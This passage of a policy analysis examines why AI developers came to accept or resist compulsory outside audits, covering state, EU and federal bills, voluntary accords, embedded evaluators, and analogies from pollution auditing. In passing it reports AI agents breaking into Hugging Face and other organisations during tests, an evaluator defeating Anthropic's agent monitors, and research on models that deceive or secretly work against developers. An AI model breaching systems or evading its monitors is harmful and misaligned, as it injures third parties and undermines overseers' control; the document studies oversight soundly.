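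Anthropic became more supportive of the bill within weeks of the amendments, which fits the view that a bill's terms determine whether developers accept it. But the amendments also made the bill less burdensome, so the view that developers accept rules that burden them little explains the shift equally well.

The bill's author tried again in 2025 with SB 53, now California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports. One draft would have added outside audits from 2030, but the final version did not. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

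Anthropic already published a framework of this kind, so the law required little new of it. Anthropic's support is what we would expect if developers back laws that are easy to comply with. But OpenAI also published a framework and was still lukewarm, so ease of compliance did not guarantee support.

### The European code and New York's audit clause

The EU's code of practice came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign, and the code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers of the riskiest models are expected to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

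OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, though Google had reservations, including a worry about exposing trade secrets. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules.

xAI's choice is awkward for anyone who thinks that developers mind inspection most, since it accepted the chapter with outside evaluators and refused the one on copyright. It fits the view that terms decide. The full signatures fit the pressure view at least as well, because these companies could not escape the underlying law without leaving Europe. Meta was under the same pressure, but it was refusing a convenient way to comply, not the law itself, so its refusal says little about whether it would turn inspectors away.

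In New York, an early version of the RAISE Act required yearly outside audits. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that had no audit requirement but set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after legislators accepted fines a tenth as large and wording closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

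The companies approved the bill after it had lost its audits and most of its penalties, as the low-cost view would predict. That doesn't prove the companies got the audits removed, because Hochul also wanted New York's law to match California's, which did not require audits.

### Illinois and the first support for compulsory audits

Illinois was an exception to this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, with its compulsory yearly audit. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it.

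The low-cost view can still explain this, because the audits test a developer only against its own framework, so a developer can limit what is audited by promising little. The fines are also small, and there is a long delay before the first audit. And a developer that already keeps its promises may want an auditor to confirm it, as the credibility view predicts. The episode is consistent with all three views and doesn't favor any of them.

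The date of OpenAI's proposal is more informative. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in early June 2026 that the Illinois legislature had just passed the bill. On 3 June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework that would build on the emerging consensus in state laws. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the framework includes independent assessment and auditing, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and security for model weights.

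CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI that month wanted compulsory federal evaluations before release of the most capable models, but thought regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy them.

OpenAI asked for compulsory outside scrutiny in June, about six weeks before the public learned of the agent break-ins, so the break-ins can't explain its request. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its incident report. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

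### OpenAI's requests to California after the break-ins

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, although it had been lukewarm about the law a year earlier. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as wanting to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It also quoted an expert who doubted that preventing a catastrophe was OpenAI's only motive.

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Two concern inspection: SB 813 deals with independent assessments of AI risk, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. Reports differ on what SB 813 would do. Nair, on the news site Forkast, describes it as making assessments compulsory. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* says it would create a framework for them, and Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías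 externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026) describes a process for accrediting organisations that governments could then use.

If the second description is right, the bills create qualified inspectors but don't require any developer to admit them, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them. The bills could still make a later inspection requirement easier to accept, because developers would know who might inspect them and by what standards. Both bills were awaiting Newsom's decision when OpenAI endorsed them.

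OpenAI gave its reasons the same day in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, where Lehane (2026) promised to push for mandatory national rules and to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes him saying that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Another OpenAI post calls the state strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that similar laws in several states become a national standard in practice. It lists California's disclosure rules and Illinois's independent verification among the essential elements.

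### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. They introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies the heaviest duties to the companies that spend most on AI.

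| | Large developer | Very large developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What outsiders judge | Whether the company follows its own safety framework | The same, and also whether its safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
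| Who inspects | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, in addition to the yearly auditor |

The FRONTIER Act would require much deeper inspection than the Illinois law. A company can pass an Illinois audit by keeping weak promises, but a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could find the promises inadequate. The verifier would see unredacted records, interview staff and examine models that the company uses only internally. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time.

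A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A single refusal that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, internal use or even development if the Secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might be expected to resist this power most. Disobeying would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30, but in most cases no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Anthropic's draft from June, by contrast, would have left the decision to a federal judge.

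### How far OpenAI's endorsement goes

On 14 September Lehane discussed the verifiers with one of the bill's sponsors at the Capitol and told reporters that OpenAI had made clear it could support them. Diario Libre, citing Politico, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal requirement that outside evaluators review developers' work.

OpenAI's support is hard to dismiss as having no consequences for the company. OpenAI is almost certainly a very large developer under the bill, so verifiers would assess whether its safeguards were good enough and tell the government what they found. But a verifier can't stop a release by itself. It can recommend changes and refer an imminent danger to the Secretary.

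OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill. Its June position could explain why, since the emergency power lets a regulator make a decision that OpenAI thought regulators should not make. If that is the reason, OpenAI accepted inspection but withheld support from the strongest penalty, as the low-cost view predicts. But the bill is 74 pages long, and companies often avoid endorsing a text that is still changing. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI's September requests included evaluation gates before deployment. A gate might mean only that the evaluation has to take place, or that a model has to pass it. Requiring a model to pass would go well beyond OpenAI's June position.

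### Other developers and the White House accord

There is less evidence about the other developers. Diario Libre reports that OpenAI told the news agency AFP it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a body to oversee AI risks. This is weaker than the article's headline, which says that those two companies also support compulsory audits. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed such an oversight body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He expected the industry to provide most of the money.

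That design fits both the view that acceptance depends on the terms and the low-cost view, because developers would help choose who inspects them. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic had asked for registered outside evaluators in its own draft bill, so its general support for compulsory review doesn't depend on what it thinks of the FRONTIER Act.

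Far more companies joined the voluntary alternative. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

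Meta had refused the European code and xAI had signed only part of it, yet both joined an accord that promises outside auditors. The accord has no fines, no licensed verifiers and no government power to demand an extra assessment. This suggests that the two companies object less to auditors than to the legal consequences of an auditor's findings. But companies also had reason to please a president who could influence their contracts and chip exports, so the signatures don't show whether they would have joined without his invitation.

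### Companies, trade bodies and political groups

A company can welcome a bill in its own name while an association it pays for fights the same bill.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers | Trade bodies and political groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Mildly favourable after amendments | Google and Meta opposed; Musk in favour | Chamber of Progress opposed |
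| SB 53 (2025) | Asked for federal or EU alternatives; sought additions in 2026 | Endorsed | | Chamber of Progress opposed |
| EU code (2025) | Signed | Signed | Google signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | CCIA's European branch critical |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | | Leading the Future campaigned against its sponsor |
| SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | | NetChoice opposed |
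| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Supported | | | |
| June federal draft (2026) | Published its own blueprint a day earlier | Proposed its own bill that month | | BSA and ITI supported |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Supports the verifiers, not the whole bill | | | CCIA wants one national standard |
| White House accord (2026) | Signed | Signed | Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed | |

Leading the Future is a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman gave the money personally, so it would be wrong to treat the fund's campaigns as OpenAI's own position, but they are still relevant. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, and Meta has set up political funds of its own. These donations are probably better evidence of what companies want than press statements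 are, because they cost more.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies including Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

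The association doesn't reject audits outright. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's head, Matt Schruers, told a conference on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The request is reasonable, but an opponent of audits could also make it to delay them, and his remarks don't show whether that was his aim.

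Trade bodies were friendlier when a bill offered them something. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that BSA and ITI, two associations of technology companies, supported the June draft, which required audits every six months but also put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. After the sponsors narrowed the freeze, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, which quoted praise from nine policy or safety groups but none from developers or trade bodies. The office chose whom to quote, so this is only a hint that the industry's enthusiasm fell when the freeze was narrowed.

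### Federal preemption as a reason to accept audits

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, gives developers a reason other than trust or safety to accept federal inspection.

Suppose five states each require their own audit at $6 million a year, so a developer pays $30 million. A federal audit costs $20 million. If the federal law replaces all five state audits, the developer saves $10 million and should support it. If the law requires the same federal audit but only as a minimum, and two states keep their stricter rules, the developer pays $20 million plus $12 million, which is $2 million more than before.

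Developers had also seen easier routes to preemption fail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's attempts at preemption was a statute. A federal law that included audits may have become the best remaining option for companies that wanted a single set of rules.

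Some state measures were weakened or defeated without action by Congress. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. xAI's lawsuit is better evidence of resistance than a critical statement, since it cost money and risked an adverse ruling, though Colorado's law was not mainly about inspecting frontier models. In Utah, a bill that would have made developers publish safety plans and report incidents passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The White House had called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), so a bill's failure isn't always evidence of what the companies wanted.

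As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The June draft's freeze was broader, but both the freeze and the draft's audits would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill's bar on state obligations has no end date.

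OpenAI's behavior is only partly consistent with wanting federal law to preempt state laws. The company wants national rules, and it argued for them when it opposed SB 1047. But if it mainly wanted to escape state laws, it would have had little reason to support Illinois's audits, ask California for stricter rules and endorse four more state bills in September. It might have done so to make the states' laws similar, which is what "reverse federalism" means, or to give Congress a reason to act.

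### The election and Trahan's rewrite

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January. They also gained six governorships, which makes further state laws more likely. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

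On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make federal law a minimum and leave stronger state laws in force. In exchange for federal audits, developers would be freed only from weaker state rules on frontier safety, rather than from most of them as before. Politico reported that the new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

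The election probably made the rewrite easier, since Trahan will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. But pressure for the rewrite began before the election. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. In July, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, one of the nine groups that had praised the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

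The larger majorities don't guarantee a law either. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but Trahan was still revising the bill on 1 December. Trump has repeatedly said he doesn't want to limit the industry. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and the Democrats have far fewer. At the December conference, neither the privacy advocate Alan Butler nor the Republican state lawmaker Doug Fiefia expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

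### Why the dates don't settle the cause

Nair writes that the attack on Hugging Face "clearly accelerated" OpenAI's turn towards regulation. The order of events makes this plausible, but several other things happened in the same months.

| Date (2026) | Change of position | Possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 June | OpenAI proposes national rules with independent audits | Illinois's bill; Trump's order of 2 June; wish for uniform rules |
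| August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Break-ins; wish to bind rivals |
| 9 September | OpenAI endorses four California bills and calls for compulsory national rules | Break-ins; faster AI progress; planned share sale |
| 14 September | OpenAI supports federal verifiers | The same, plus Amodei's essay two days earlier |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Break-ins; the president's invitation; fear of stricter law |
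| 19 November | Trahan lets stronger state laws stand | Election; objections from states since June |

Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors dislike uncertainty about future regulation, and a company about to sell them shares has more reason to look responsible. That would fit the credibility view, with investors as the audience, and OpenAI might have pushed for mandatory rules even without a break-in.

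Public opinion had also turned before July. Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey from earlier in the year in which 65 percent of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. OpenAI may have expected the November election to produce a less friendly Congress and moved in September to get better terms while it still had Republican partners.

A comparison between developers whose agents caused the break-ins and other developers cannot isolate the effect of the break-ins, because developers share a reputation and no company was unaffected. OpenAI's public position moved a long way after July, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed outside review in June. Hassabis proposed his oversight body although DeepMind had no part in the July attack.

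The timing of the legislators' bill is just as hard to interpret. Trahan and Obernolte introduced it one week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy said their statements showed they had been watching the news. But he also credited the bill's improvements to seven weeks of work, six of them before the disclosure. The attack may have done more to draw attention to the bill than to shape its text.

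The break-ins most plausibly explain why OpenAI moved so quickly between August and mid-September, and perhaps why it was willing to let outsiders judge whether its safeguards are adequate. They don't explain why it accepted audits at all. The Illinois law, the wish for uniform national rules and the light burden of being audited against one's own promises are more likely reasons, because all three were in place by early June.

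Trahan's rewrite will help distinguish between OpenAI's remaining possible motives, because it keeps verification but removes much of the preemption of state law. If OpenAI still supports the verifiers once the full text is out, it probably wants them for reasons other than escaping state law. If it withdraws its support, it probably supported them partly to get the preemption, unless it is objecting to the new audits of self-improving AI.

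## Does inspection stay strict once it has been accepted?

A company can agree to inspection and still choose a lenient inspector, limit what the inspector sees, or end the arrangement after a critical report. Chinese auditors kept admitting American inspectors who found serious faults in their work, but they did so under threat of a trading ban. Most outsiders now working inside AI companies are there by invitation.

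### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Many polluting plants there must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants to test whether this distorted the reports.

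About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

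The plants with the new auditors also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

In a parallel experiment with the same regulator, the same four economists doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspectors visited plants at random, whereas the regulator was already sending its own inspectors to the plants most likely to break the rules. Adding inspections therefore doesn't necessarily make inspection stricter.

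The audit experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and rechecked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also concerned something easy to measure, since a second engineer can return to a chimney and take another reading. An auditor who calls an AI developer's safeguards adequate is making a judgment, which is easier to slant and harder to disprove. The nearest equivalent to a recheck would be a second evaluator who examines the same system and publishes any disagreement.

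### An industry that checked itself

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. They found that members polluted more to begin with, and found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

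Later research found worse results for pollution but better results for accidents. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. In a companion study, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. An explosion is costly for the owner and embarrassing for the whole industry, while few people notice routine emissions. If that explains the difference, AI developers may police themselves fairly well against break-ins by their agents, which victims notice, but less well against faults that only insiders can see.

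The association later required members to obtain outside certification, so these results describe only the early programme.

### Promises to the White House and to attorneys general

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

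A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, so a zero doesn't prove that its weights were unprotected. The public couldn't tell whether the company was being secretive or negligent, but an inspector could have. Companies' own reports don't solve this problem. For example, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its commitments that described its safety teams and an internal advisory group, but the company was describing itself.

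OpenAI made later promises to state attorneys general when it restructured as a business. Its non-profit parent was to keep control of some safety decisions, including how quickly to resume work on models after an incident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, found that the non-profit had made progress on its charitable goals, but saw early warning signs that its oversight of safety was falling short. The group has campaigned on the restructuring and relied on public information, so its findings give the attorneys general reason to investigate but do not prove a breach.

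### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

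The change fits the two-firm race described earlier, in which a firm that holds back alone does badly. Anthropic may have been right that a lone pause would achieve little. But Anthropic made the promise and also decided when it stopped applying, and nobody else had the power to object. A law or contract could have included the same exception for competition, but someone else would have judged whether Anthropic's lead was significant.

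Anthropic also adopted public safety goals and regular risk reports that outsiders can review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

Anthropic also still controls the thresholds in its policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automating AI research among the changes to the policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

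METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current models. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had already said in an earlier filing that it might meet the threshold very soon.

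### The first evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials of embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

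Amodei and Altman promised much more in September. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings without editorial control by Anthropic, and OpenAI said that assessors should have editorial independence. But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors.

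Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly.

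Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, has the lowest of three levels of access, at which evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

### OpenAI's narrower access

OpenAI's programme started later and is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

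Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a large gap, because an unreleased model carried out much of what alarmed people about the July attack, with agents acting inside a test that no customer saw. A board committee at OpenAI's non-profit parent will receive the complete findings.

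Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's summary of its terms, under which OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

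OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may approach. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them, according to an NPR report carried in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A critic quoted there said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

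Employees may also be wary of talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but either way, colleagues who heard that explanation have a reason to say less to evaluators.

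Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

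### Independence under contract and under Illinois law

In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories say, among other things, that evaluators should control what their reports say, have no other significant business with the company, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. They also ask companies to admit several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements, which would work something like Gujarat's rechecks.

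Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic has named, does not seem to meet the condition on other business. Anthropic chose the consulting firm and pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture may still do honest work, but a harsh report could endanger a much larger commercial relationship. METR and Transluce don't accept payment for their assessments, so the AI companies have less financial influence over them, but both still need the companies' permission to return.

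The Illinois law also lets each developer hire its own auditor.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Illinois audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The developer |
| Payment | METR accepts none | Transluce accepts none, but OpenAI covers computing costs | The developer hires the auditor |
| What the assessor examines | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, tests and documents | Whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework |
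| What the public sees | Findings with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Findings about released models, with redactions | A summary and a redacted copy |
| How long it lasts | Ongoing | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned | Every year from 2028 |
| Whether the company can refuse | Yes | Yes | No |

The Illinois law is stronger than the voluntary arrangements because it makes the audit compulsory, but it still lets developers choose their auditors, the practice that corrupted reports in Gujarat. A developer that disliked one year's report could presumably look for a more lenient firm the next. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk by barring auditors with a financial interest in the company and adding government-licensed verifiers. Illinois could come closer to the Gujarat reform by assigning accredited auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

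### Two unwelcome reports about Anthropic

METR has published two reports that criticised Anthropic's account of its own risks. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, kept that judgment.

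Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more data. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

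METR said in May that Anthropic's case was inadequate, yet METR had broader access by October. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's cooperation can survive criticism. But the November findings were less damaging than they might seem, because investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast, even if it worries people who study AI risk.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder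 to check.

His argument is reasonable, but readers can't judge whether the redactions went further than necessary, though a government official with the right to read the full version could. McCandlish also said that this work began before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how the new arrangement will work when METR finds something serious.

### What voluntary access can build

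Supporters of voluntary inspection can reply that a strict mandate would fail today because too few people know how to inspect an AI company. They have a good example in the July investigation at OpenAI, where a legal right of entry wouldn't have solved the investigators' problem. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

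Voluntary trials have already produced some inspection methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts so that each new evaluator doesn't have to negotiate from scratch. Lawmakers could later turn the terms that work into legal requirements, and staff trained in these trials could become official inspectors.

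This reply is stronger for AI than it would have been in Gujarat, where the auditors already knew how to measure smoke. But a company can still decline to invite a skilled evaluator back. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Voluntary programmes could also delay a mandate if legislators conclude that the problem is solved, much as the Alliance gave retailers an alternative to the Bangladesh Accord.

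Charnock and colleagues want developers to start now, with continuous access for assessors and detailed public reports at least every three months. They also want assessors to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. Without a government body to report to, an assessor can warn the company and perhaps the public of a danger but can't make the company act.

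### A finding that delays a release

The clearest test would be an outside evaluator who publishes a serious finding before a release, a developer that disagrees with it, and a release that waits anyway. The best-known events of 2026 each fall short:

- METR's May review was critical, but Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February.
- METR's November review questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed a threshold, but agreed that the risk from the July models was low, so it gave no strong reason to hold back a model.
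- OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- Anthropic chose for itself to delay training its next model, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, as reported by Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

The last two cases show that developers sometimes accept costly delays, but both companies kept control of the decision. No assessor at either company can stop a release. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, so the first test of binding inspection may come from Europe.

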